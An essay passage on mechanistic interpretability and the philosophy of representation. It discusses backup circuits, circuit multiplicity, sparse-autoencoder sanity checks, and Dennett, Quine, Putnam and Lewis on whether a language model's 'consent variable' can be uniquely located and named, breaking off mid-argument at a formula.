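Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened the main signal in steps. They gave four chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, true statements and false versions of the same statements, and asked for a verdict on each. In every model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values on the line between their activation on a statement and their activation on its opposite. The position on this line is the dose $\lambda$, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 halfway, and −1 when the neuron has the opposite statement's activation. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict was then close to a straight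 line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$, so its contribution rises as the main signal falls. Of the 81 later components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between. In these models, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change.

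Ahmad and colleagues then tested the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could influence followed the straight-line pattern, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the well-known backups are couplings already active in the normal model. But the layer-10 suppressor from the earlier research dominates the result, with a slope of −0.89. Of the seven backups among the ten heads, five had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, and the other two had slopes not reliably different from zero.

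A negative slope also doesn't prove that a head opposes the answer, because a head that always helps, and helps more as the main heads weaken, has a negative slope too. Gong and colleagues found that, as a group, the documented backups added 0.57 to the right name's lead in the normal model and 1.68 after the removal of the name movers, so the group was already helping before the removal.

Researchers can tell a backup from a counterweight by removing the later component alone from the intact model. The answer should get stronger if the component is a counterweight and stay the same if it is a dormant backup. Freezing the component after damage is less useful here because it prevents both a backup from stepping in and a counterweight from relaxing. Conditional co-ablation would tend to overlook a pure counterweight, because the size of its effect shrinks when the main component is removed.

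Both kinds of repair can occur in one model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in GPT-2 XL, then measured where the repair came from. The right name's lead recovered by 0.97 points, of which 0.32 came from suppressor heads that weakened their suppression, 0.51 from other components, and most of the rest from rescaling. The 0.51 may still include some weakened suppression, because it is the net change in every component that the researchers had not classed as a suppressor.

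Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data. They removed retrieval heads until the direct loss was 0.5 points. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss. In the model with 12 billion, about 0.38 points remained. With no heads removed, suppression was also much weaker in the larger model, at 5% of the right name's lead compared with 25%, so there was less of it to release. If the trend continues, removing a component from a large model may measure its importance more accurately. However, this evidence concerns one task, and 12 billion parameters is small for a current model.

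### Several circuits in an undamaged network

A task can also have several adequate circuits in an undamaged network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

XOR can be computed in more than one way. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are. Another checks whether the left is on without the right, or the right without the left. Only the first has a separate step for whether at least one input is on, so the two algorithms imply different answers to whether the network has a variable for that fact.

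Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They counted a match as perfect if swapping activations between inputs always had the effect expected from the algorithm, and they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

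The number of interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. It fell when the researchers trained a network on up to four logic gates at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model must fit far more tasks into its components, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many circuits it has for consent.

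Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for multiple circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D" and later "A B C" the model should write "D". They drew the tokens from four ranges of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed set, and ran the search three times for each set in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

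Connections from one frequency range also helped with the others, although the circuits had looked specialised because those for rare tokens had different and more numerous connections. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most ranges shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between ranges confirmed that they were interchangeable. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent circuits each time. As a check, they trained small models to use two different mechanisms for two versions of a task, and the same tests correctly distinguished the mechanisms.

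Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, also studied GPT-2 small on the name task, but varied the method of analysis instead of the input and got a less reassuring result. Mahale combined published choices, such as how to remove a component and how to measure the damage, into 15,840 settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than chance.

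Mahale also converted each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. Even among circuits of the same size, the part of the network responsible differed in 27% of pairs.

The disagreement with Makou and colleagues may come partly from circuit size. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small may capture different parts of one mechanism rather than different mechanisms. Mahale found that the smallest circuits differed most in what they did. But anyone locating consent would have to choose a method and a circuit size, and these results suggest that the choice could determine whether the answer is "early" or "late".

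### More alternatives when the model is unsure

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of a group of neurons in Qwen, Llama and Gemma language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions had two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asked only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, "France", to the final answer, "Paris". Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

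Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, occurring in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's lead was below 4 points but only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because the cut-off was set after some of the results had been seen and the questions differed in other ways.

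Adding up the neurons' separate effects could produce the same pattern. If each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.8 points, any four can overturn a lead of 3, which leaves room for three separate groups. Overturning a lead of 6 takes eight neurons, and the remaining four aren't enough. The effects in Yavuz's experiment were roughly additive, so an alternative group might reflect a close decision rather than a backup mechanism. For consent, this would make the location hardest to pin down in borderline cases, such as a patient who nodded while half asleep.

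Yavuz also shows that removing a group of neurons can impair a model's answers even if those neurons don't carry the relevant information. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons to be active, but they apparently didn't indicate which city was right. An attention head whose removal disrupted a model's judgments about consent could likewise be supplying a constant signal that later layers depend on.

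### "The consent variable is here"

If a model has backups, the statement that its consent variable is in head A can be incomplete even when every experiment on head A was sound. Having backups doesn't show that the model has several concepts of consent. In the OR example, A and B could both write to the same direction in the activation, and the later layer could read only that direction. A and B would then each compute whether the patient consented, but a single variable would carry the result. The uniqueness claim allows any quantity that can be computed from the activations, so the value along this shared direction counts as one candidate.

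Backups threaten the single concept only if they carry different content. Suppose that head A detects consent but head B detects signed forms. The two agree on nearly all hospital records, so B covers for A and looks like a backup for consent. The unusual records tell them apart:

| Record | A | B | Model sees consent | With A removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient agreed and signed | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
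| Patient agreed aloud, never signed | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Patient signed while sedated | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Patient refused | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Removing A changes nothing in the first and last rows. In the second row, what remains after the removal detects paperwork. In the third, the undamaged model already classifies a sedated patient's signature as consent, so the combined variable tracks "consent or a signed form". The name circuit gives some reason to expect such mixtures, since several of its backups did something different from the name movers until the name movers were removed.

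A researcher could remove the main component for consent, find what takes over, and test that backup on records where consent is absent despite its usual signs, or present without them. If the backup still produces the right answers, the model has one concept carried by more than one component, though this leaves open whether "consent" then names either component or what they share. If the backup produces different mistakes, the two components are rival candidates for what "consent" names in the model. Testing only the undamaged model, one component at a time, can't distinguish these outcomes.

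## Is a feature a real thing in the network or a useful description of it?

To decide whether a backup carries the same concept as the component it replaces, we need some idea of what it means for a network to have a concept. Realists about features think that a trained network has definite features, which we can discover more or less well with tools such as SAEs. Deflationists think that talk of a "consent feature" is a useful description of what the network does, with no further fact behind it. The two views therefore treat the uniqueness claim differently. If two dictionaries divide up consent differently, a realist must conclude that at least one has failed to find the model's own features, while a deflationist can accept both as good descriptions.

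The layer 34 latent in Gemma-2-27B is a good test case because it looked like the best match for "consent" in the published catalogues but may only detect the root "consens". It fires on about 480 tokens in a million.

### The latent and what it is about

It helps to distinguish a representation's vehicle, the part inside the network, from its content, which is what it represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows how easily the two are confused with the example of a 2020 article on image classifiers that uses "feature" for both. Williams and colleagues add that vehicles act on one another and eventually produce the output, while their contents let us make sense of why they act as they do.

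For the Gemma latent, the vehicle is a direction in a space of 4,608 dimensions. Every direction in that space exists, including countless ones that nobody would call features, so a realist about vehicles must also claim that the model's later layers use this one as a unit. Training the SAE doesn't show that by itself, because the SAE only learned to reconstruct recorded activations. A realist about content must claim that the direction stands for consent and not, for example, for words spelled with "consen". Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

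### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) asks whether beliefs are real or useful fictions, and defends a mild realism between the two. His example is a grid of 900 dots that a program prints as black and white bars with random noise. Sending the grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing it as bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer if there aren't too many exceptions. If the program flips a quarter of the dots at random, listing the exceptions takes about 730 bits. If it flips half of them, the list takes all 900 bits and the description saves nothing.

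Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". In his example, a program prints bars on several grids of dots, with varying amounts of noise. When the noise reaches half, the bars are no longer a real pattern in the grid, even though the same program printed them.

The same test works for the Gemma latent if we ignore how strongly it fires. A record of whether it fires on each of a million tokens takes a million bits. Listing the positions of the 480 firings is much cheaper, because picking out one such list from all the possible ones takes

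$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{480} \approx 5{,}980 \text{ bits}$$

or about 12.5 bits per firing. This saving comes entirely from the latent's rarity. A rule about consent should therefore have to beat the list, not just the full record.

Suppose a consent rule takes 200 bits to state and is wrong about 60 of the million tokens, while a spelling rule takes 100 bits and is wrong about 67. Nobody has measured these figures for the Gemma latent, but they show how the comparison works.

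| Description of the firings | Bits for the rule | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of all firings | 0 | 480 | 5,980 | 5,980 |
| Fires where somebody agrees to something | 200 | 60 | 924 | 1,124 |
| Fires on words containing "consen" | 100 | 67 | 1,021 | 1,121 |

Both rules describe real patterns by Dennett's test, since each saves about 80% of the bits in the list. But they make different predictions for some tokens. If a patient nods and holds out an arm, the consent rule predicts that the latent fires, and the spelling rule predicts that it doesn't. For "consensus" in an article about economic forecasts, the predictions are reversed.

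### When two patterns both pay

Dennett thought such rivalries could be permanent. He imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both get rich, and Jones sees no reason to call his pattern an illusion. Dennett extended this to two interpretations of one person's beliefs. Both might predict well over the long run and still disagree about crucial cases, and he held that no deeper fact would show which one described the person's real beliefs.

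The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are two ways of reporting the same temperatures. Dennett thought this comparison too mild because, on his account, rival interpretations can lead to different predictions. He allowed that evidence can refute an interpretation, for example if its defenders need ever stranger explanations for its failures. In the arithmetic above, each of these explanations would add bits until the interpretation no longer saved any.

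It is less clear that two descriptions of a latent could stay tied permanently. Dennett's rivals stay tied only if neither can find a pattern in its own errors. A researcher who saw that the spelling rule usually failed on "consensus" could exclude that word, and the improved rule might do better than both the original and its rival. Researchers can also run as much text as they like and record every firing, which nobody can do with a person's beliefs. Over enough text, the length of the rule itself matters less and less, and the rule with fewer exceptions gives the shorter total description. But Dennett's test doesn't require the shortest description, so the other rule would still count as a real pattern.

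The encoder formula itself is a rule with no exceptions. At 16 bits for each of its 4,608 weights, it takes about 74,000 bits to write down, twelve times as many as the list, and it would become shorter than the list only on samples of more than about 12 million tokens. It also requires the model's activations as input and has no term for consent. Dennett saw the same trade-off in predicting people, in that a full physical description makes fewer errors than talk of beliefs but usually takes far too much work to use.

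Which rule is shorter also depends on the text. If a million tokens include 200 more cases of patients who agree without words, and the latent doesn't activate on them, the consent rule has 260 exceptions and takes about 3,670 bits, while the spelling rule still takes 1,121. If the text instead contains 200 more uses of "consensus", and the latent doesn't activate on those, the spelling rule takes about 3,650 bits and the consent rule still takes 1,124. Both rules are still shorter than the list in either case.

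### Does any pattern fail to be real?

McAllister (2026) uses this dependence to object to Dennett's test in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* Suppose that a pattern with a genuine cause gives the shortest description of some data. If the other causes change, the noise changes too, and a spurious pattern may then give a shorter description, even though the original cause still produces its pattern. Description length therefore depends on the noise as well as the pattern, so we can't use it to determine which patterns are real.

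McAllister also rejects successful prediction as a test. He argues that a pattern that fits new data badly is still in the data, just with more noise, and that people choose how much noise is acceptable. He concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to be real. On this view, the firings of the Gemma latent contain the consent pattern, the spelling pattern and endless others, including "fires on every thousandth token", which would have a huge number of exceptions.

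His positive argument is that causes in the world produce everything in a dataset, so any part one singles out must have a cause. He gives the example of astronomers who ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their recordings of starlight. A later researcher used those marks to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

The example shows that noise can have a cause worth studying, but not that every way of dividing up the data matches a cause. If a latent fires with strength 3, that is also 1,003 minus 1,000, but nothing in the network produced the 1,003, because the causes determine the total and not how to split it. McAllister also leaves open whether one structure in the world could produce many patterns. If it could, a realist about features could say that the consent pattern and the spelling pattern are both effects of a single variable in the model. And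 if every pattern is real, calling the consent pattern real doesn't help a hospital find out which pattern its model's flags depend on.

### The no-miracles argument

Realists usually want more than a short description before they call something real. Their best-known argument in the philosophy of science is that our best scientific theories predict so many new results that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Realists conclude that these theories are roughly true and that the unseen things in them, such as electrons, exist.

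Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this argument first to the network and then to a researcher's explanation of it. The network predicts well on data outside its training set, so its representations probably correspond to things in the world. If the researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations respond to interventions as representations should, then the explanation probably matches what the network is doing. They conclude that we should be realists about features as variables in the computation. They also hold that a network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

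They take three conditions for a representation from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding. To count as a representation of consent, the activation along the Gemma latent's direction would have to meet all three:

- **Information:** a probe can tell from the activation whether somebody consented.
- **Use:** removing that information makes the model worse at tasks that depend on consent.
- **Misrepresentation:** copying the activation from a record where a patient agreed into one where the patient refused makes the model treat the refusal as consent.

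The catalogue data are relevant only to the first condition, and they are weak evidence even about that, because a list of labels and promoted tokens doesn't show whether the latent responds differently to consent and refusal.

The model's success gives us reason to think that its features track something in the world, but success alone doesn't show what they track. Consent and signed forms go together in nearly all hospital records, so a model that tracked forms rather than consent would also do well.

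It also doesn't follow that the explanation is unique, because two different explanations can both be roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, and that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed sparse, linear features. There could still be a single ur-explanation that researchers approximate with different levels of precision, but then a latent's usefulness to one researcher is only weak evidence that the ur-explanation contains it. If the atomic theory's postulate holds for language models, the theory would give realists a firmer argument for one set of vehicles, but it would still leave the content of each vehicle open.

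Successful intervention seems more persuasive, since intervening on a mere description shouldn't change anything. If raising the Gemma latent made a model stop flagging operations that patients had refused, we would naturally call the latent a real part of the mechanism. Dennett would accept that result without accepting what he called industrial-strength realism, the view that beliefs are definite structures in the head. He held that anyone who finds a predictive pattern has found a causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws more people in New York than in Tokyo, and the sign's meaning predicts this far better than its colour does. The meaning affects how many people come in, although it isn't a separate piece of the sign.

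### How often would a false account succeed?

The no-miracles argument depends on false explanations rarely succeeding. Suppose that one in ten proposed features is real, and that a real one passes the usual tests 90% of the time. If a spurious one passes only 1% of the time, a feature that passes has a 91% chance of being real. If spurious ones pass 80% of the time, the chance is 11%, barely above the 10% before the tests.

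Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well SAEs score when some of their parts can't learn freely. They trained three restricted versions on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first kept the decoder directions at random values, so the encoder could only learn when to use them. The second kept the encoder's weights random and learned only the thresholds and the decoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at least 0.8.

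| Test | SAEs with restricted parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of machine-written labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting labelled concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most for the argument from intervention. If SAEs with restricted parts support targeted edits as well as trained ones do, a successful edit can't show that the latent matches one of the model's own units.

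The soft-frozen SAEs are less random than they sound, though. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, which is far more than chance would give and leaves plenty of room to learn. In the other two versions, the trainable half of the SAE could compensate for the frozen half. So trained SAEs may still have learned something real, but the close scores make high scores poor evidence of it.

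Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. Consent is a rare topic, so a model could have a real consent feature without any published latent matching it.

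Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE and found a related reason for caution. SAEs trained on models with random weights often get label scores close to those for trained models. They suggest that text may already have a sparse structure, since most words are rare, and that a random network may pass it on. Alternatively, the random network may create or strengthen such a structure itself.

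Even in a random network that had learned nothing, a latent that fires on the word "consent" would pass Dennett's test, because a spelling rule would describe its firings in very few bits. To exclude this case, a deflationist who asks only for short and accurate descriptions must add a further requirement, such as that the pattern help explain how the trained model behaves.

Later work has done more to extend this control than to answer the challenge it poses, and the results vary. Heap and colleagues report that the gap between trained and random models was wider in small models. They also cite research in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones, but they doubt that this result carries over to language. In GPT-2, however, most of the latents that reappeared across training seeds vanished when Gerasimov and colleagues randomised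 the model's weights. The same comparison could be made for Gemma-2-27B. If an SAE trained on a randomised copy also had a latent that fired on the "consen" words, the published latent's firing on those words would be no evidence of a learned concept.

### Features as a gloss

The strong feature hypothesis, the most ambitious form of realism, holds that all of a network's representations are directions, each of which stands for something people can understand. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the network's whole computation. The weaker claim, that networks represent some things as directions, has much better support. The arrangement of months on a ring counts against the strong version, because no single direction gives a month's position.

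The strong hypothesis also faces a regress. Suppose a model recognises consent by activating a consent feature. We still need to explain what activates that feature in the right cases and why later layers respond to it correctly. If the answer is always another feature, the explanation never ends. At some point the network must process its input correctly without a separate feature for the rule it is following.

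Dennett made a similar point earlier with a chess program. A player might predict the program's moves well by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early, although no line of its code states that aim. The tendency comes from many other rules working together. A language model's respect for consent could likewise come from thousands of small tendencies, such as asking a question in one situation and declining in another. Ablating the Gemma latent might then change very little, but that would not show that the model ignores consent.

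A network may also use variables that have no everyday meaning. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which affects the result but doesn't stand for anything in the program's input. Someone who judged a similar variable in a network by the passages that activate it would find it uninterpretable. Labels based on a latent's strongest activations have the same problem, because they describe the model's input and not what the latent does inside the model.

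In her deflationary account of content, the philosopher Frances Egan distinguishes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes from the everyday content that researchers assign to it. A theory of vision might specify that certain cells apply a particular mathematical filter to the pattern of light reaching the eye. For Egan, saying that the cells "represent edges" is a gloss that connects the mathematics to what the researchers wanted to explain, which is how we see objects. The gloss is useful, but it isn't part of the theory, and it depends partly on the researchers' interests.

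On Egan's account, the theory of the Gemma latent has two parts: the latent takes a weighted sum of the activation's 4,608 numbers and fires if the result is high enough, and the model then uses that result in certain ways. "Consent" is a gloss on this theory. Someone studying medical ethics might call it a consent latent, and someone studying how the model handles word forms might call it a "consen" latent, without disagreeing about anything in the network. A gloss can still be criticised if it leads people to expect the wrong behaviour. If the latent doesn't fire when patients agree without using the word, "consent" is a bad gloss for checking hospital records, whatever the latent's mathematical function is.

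Williams and colleagues defend a more moderate pluralism. Biologists explain a neuron's firing by the channels that let charged particles into the cell, and explain larger processes in the brain by the firing of neurons. Neither level is the only real one, and which matters more depends on the purpose. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. A large dictionary might then be better for finding passages about medical consent, and a small one for measuring how often a model deals with consent at all. This fits the way many researchers already use SAEs, to explore a model and form hypotheses that they then test by other means.

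Pluralism is easier to defend for descriptions at different levels than for competing descriptions, though. Channels and neurons fit into one account because the channels explain how the neurons fire. The consent rule and the spelling rule give conflicting predictions about the same latent on the same token, so they can't both be complete accounts of when it fires. Researchers can test much of this conflict by writing passages with silent agreement, with "consensus" and with refusals that contain the word "consent", and checking where the latent fires. Realists and deflationists can agree about every result, and they disagree only if several contents still fit after all such tests. A realist about content will then hold that the latent nevertheless represents one of them, while a deflationist will hold that there is nothing left to find out.

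## Can any fact settle which candidate a word refers to?

Suppose several internal variables still fit "consent" after every test. One of them may be the right one for a reason nobody has found, there may be no fact that makes any of them right, or "consent" may name a family that includes them all. The test results would be the same in all three cases.

An example from Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, helps to separate them. A detective says that "Jack the Ripper" did this, that and the other, and the name comes to refer to whoever best fits the description. If one man committed the murders and left no evidence, the name refers to him, although nobody will ever identify him. If two men fit the description about equally well, and better than anyone else, Lewis holds that the name refers equally to both. No discovery would then show which was the real Jack. A word for a family works differently.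 People who learn that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, usually conclude that there are two kinds of jade, whereas nobody would conclude that the two men were two kinds of Jack the Ripper.

Researchers introduce the phrase "the model's consent variable" much as the detective introduces the name. They list conditions and hope that something in the network meets them. If a candidate's training history makes it the right one, the phrase refers to it even if the company has deleted the training records and nobody can find out. If neither history nor anything else favours a candidate, the phrase has no settled referent unless someone stipulates one. If the candidates are separate directions for medical, sexual and contractual consent, the phrase may name a kind of variable that includes all three, as "jade" names both jadeite and nephrite, and it would make no sense to ask which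 is the real one.

### Rabbits and rabbit stages

W. V. Quine gave the best-known argument that reference is indeterminate. He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But as *Concept Alignment* (2024) explains, "gavagai" could also mean a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or an attached part of a rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are a rabbit stage and an attached rabbit part, so the linguist can't tell them apart by pointing. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could translate it as "belongs to the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that no fact determines which translation is right, a thesis philosophers call the inscrutability of reference.

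*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) uses Quine's argument to explain an image classifier for which "wolf" meant snow. But Quine's argument needs candidates that no case can separate, and a picture of a wolf on grass separates wolves from snow. Similarly, a patient who agreed aloud but never signed a form separates consent from paperwork.

Some reinterpretations of a word work better than others. In *Gavagai again*, the philosopher Robert Williams (2007) wrote out rules for a fragment of English in which "rabbit" applies to stages or to parts of rabbits. The version with parts faces an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Any part of a rabbit's ear is both part of a rabbit and part of an ear, so "something is both a rabbit and an ear" comes out true, which no ordinary speaker would accept. Williams can avoid this by letting the meaning of "rabbit" shift with context, but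 he has no good explanation of why it couldn't also shift in the middle of Fodor's sentence.

Stages do much better as candidates for what "rabbit" refers to. "A rabbit was running and is now sitting still" is true if a stage that is sitting now belongs with an earlier stage that was running. A rabbit has endlessly many stages in one afternoon, but the rules can count all the stages that belong together as one rabbit. Robert Williams concludes that the case for inscrutability between rabbits and their stages looks strong. Requiring a causal link between a word and its referent doesn't remove this inscrutability, because whatever has causal contact with a rabbit typically has contact with its stages too.

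Networks contain pairs like this, such as a value that layer 20 passes unchanged to layer 21. "The consent variable" could refer to the value at either layer, or to its whole path through the network. A researcher can separate the two values, as Quine's linguist can't, by changing the value at layer 21 and leaving it alone at layer 20. Quine's argument may well still hold here, but whether the model tracks consent or paperwork doesn't depend on which of these the phrase refers to.

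### Putnam's permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for the more disturbing conclusion that a word's rival referents need not be close to each other. Suppose that Ana and Ben consented to operations and Cleo refused. Now suppose that every name shifts to the next person, so that "Ana" refers to Ben, "Ben" to Cleo and "Cleo" to Ana, and that "consented" shifts in the same way, so that it applies to Ben and Cleo.

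| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana consented" | Ana is one of Ana and Ben | Ben is one of Ben and Cleo | true |
| "Ben consented" | Ben is one of Ana and Ben | Cleo is one of Ben and Cleo | true |
| "Cleo consented" | Cleo is one of Ana and Ben | Ana is one of Ben and Cleo | false |

The same trick works for any number of objects. Let $\pi$ be a permutation, a rule that sends every object to an object, with no two going to the same one and none left out. If a name refers to $\pi(o)$ instead of $o$, and a predicate that applied to the set $F$ now applies to the set $\pi(F)$ of shifted objects, then

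$$\pi(o) \in \pi(F) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad o \in F$$

If we change which things names refer to, we can also change which pairs of things a relation such as "operated on" holds between, so that the same sentences stay true. Even a complete list of true sentences would therefore not determine what the words in them refer to.

*Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) gives an example from Putnam (1981). The invented word "cat\*" refers to cherries when some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, to cats when some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, and to quarks otherwise. "Mat\*" refers to trees in the first case, mats in the second and quarks in the third. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is then true exactly when "A cat is on a mat" is true.

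Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, rejected the reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. He argued that it is just as puzzling how "causes" gets its referent. Shifting the referent of "causes" along with those of all other words leaves the sentence "cats cause people to say 'cat'" true. Putnam used the argument to attack a form of realism on which even an ideal theory, one that passes every possible test, might be false, not to suggest that "cat" might really mean cherries.

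Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood the proposal, which was that reference must follow actual causes, not merely that a sentence about causes must come out true on some reading. In an ablation, for example, a researcher removes a direction, and whether the flags on the hospital records change does not depend on what anyone takes the word "cause" to refer to. Requiring that a consent variable actually cause the flags therefore excludes candidates that would qualify if "cause" were reinterpreted.

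Lewis preferred a different constraint, naturalness. Most possible classes are arbitrary collections, and only a few have boundaries that follow real similarities among things. Lewis held that these natural classes make better referents, and that a class is less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to the basic properties of physics. On his view, the right interpretation best balances the naturalness of referents against the truth of what people say. In the example, the class of Ben and Cleo is a poor referent for "consented", because one consented, the other refused, and only the shift groups them together.

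According to van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), this solution requires believing that classes are real and that they divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Lewis thought that physics already assumes this division when it identifies properties such as mass and charge. That is less reassuring for consent, which is far removed from the properties physics studies. But a real causal constraint would also block the permutation, so the reply to Putnam doesn't depend on naturalness. The permutation argument also applies equally to "token" and "layer", so it gives no special reason to doubt value words.

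Naturalness helps much less when the candidates are close. Lewis conceded in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible as referents than rabbits, if at all. He also thought it was vague how much naturalness should count against truth, so some indeterminacy will remain. In his view, a sensible realist can live with that.

### When a patient agrees to a false description

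Researchers are much more likely to face close rivals than candidates as different as cherries and cats. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation will remove a cyst, but plans to remove the whole ovary. The patient agrees, and the surgeon removes the ovary. As most people use the word, she did not consent to that operation. Now suppose the model has two variables. The agreement variable is 1 if the patient agreed to the operation as the staff described it. The validity variable is 1 if she agreed and the description was true. Descriptions are nearly always true, so the two variables match on all ordinary records.

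Lewis's balance of naturalness against fit with usage does not clearly favor either agreement or validity. Agreement is simpler to define and so probably more natural, while validity fits better with what people say about deceived patients. Philosophers' theories of what gives an internal state its content suggest other facts that might settle the question.

On an informational theory, a state is about whatever it carries information about, as the rings of a tree carry information about its age. The relevant facts are how often each variable is 1 when patients consented and 0 when they didn't. If no record contains a false description, the two variables tie. Adding records of deceived patients may not favour the validity variable. Suppose that, in 10,000 records, one contains a false description and the validity variable, which is harder to compute, is wrong on five others. The agreement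 variable is wrong only on the record with the false description, so the statistics favour it, even though it is wrong about every deceived patient.

Purely informational theories also have trouble explaining mistakes. If the agreement variable is 1 for a deceived patient, it could be misrepresenting her as having consented, or correctly representing that she agreed to what she heard. The variable carries more information about agreement than about consent, so on these theories its value is correct. The same reasoning would turn any error into a correct representation of something else. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recounts Fodor's argument that a state's causes alone are not enough to determine its content.

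On a causal theory, the relevant facts are about what causes each variable to rise. The two variables do respond to different things: if a researcher rewrites a record so that only the truth of the surgeon's description changes, the validity variable will drop to 0 while the agreement variable stays at 1. But both respond to words in a record, and are connected to patients only through the people who wrote it. If the surgeon also lied in the record, both variables are 1. A causal theorist has to explain why the content is the patient's decision, and not the writer's belief about it or the words on the page.

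Causal tests are more convincing when the content of a representation is not in dispute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation changed its behaviour. The moves determine what is on each square, so there is no case like the deceived patient, where the candidates differ. The overview also warns that two models can have similarly arranged representations without being sensitive to the same property. On ordinary records, a model that tracked only whether patients agreed could look just like one that tracked whether their consent was valid.

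The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a representation's content depends on its function, which in turn depends on its history. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why natural selection preserved hearts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training can play the role of natural selection, since it shapes a model's weights to reduce the loss. The relevant facts would then be the training examples and the weight changes each one caused.

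Suppose a later layer adds up the agreement variable $a$ and the validity variable $v$, with a weight for each, and the model flags the operation if the total is below 0.5:

$$o = w_a\,a + w_v\,v$$

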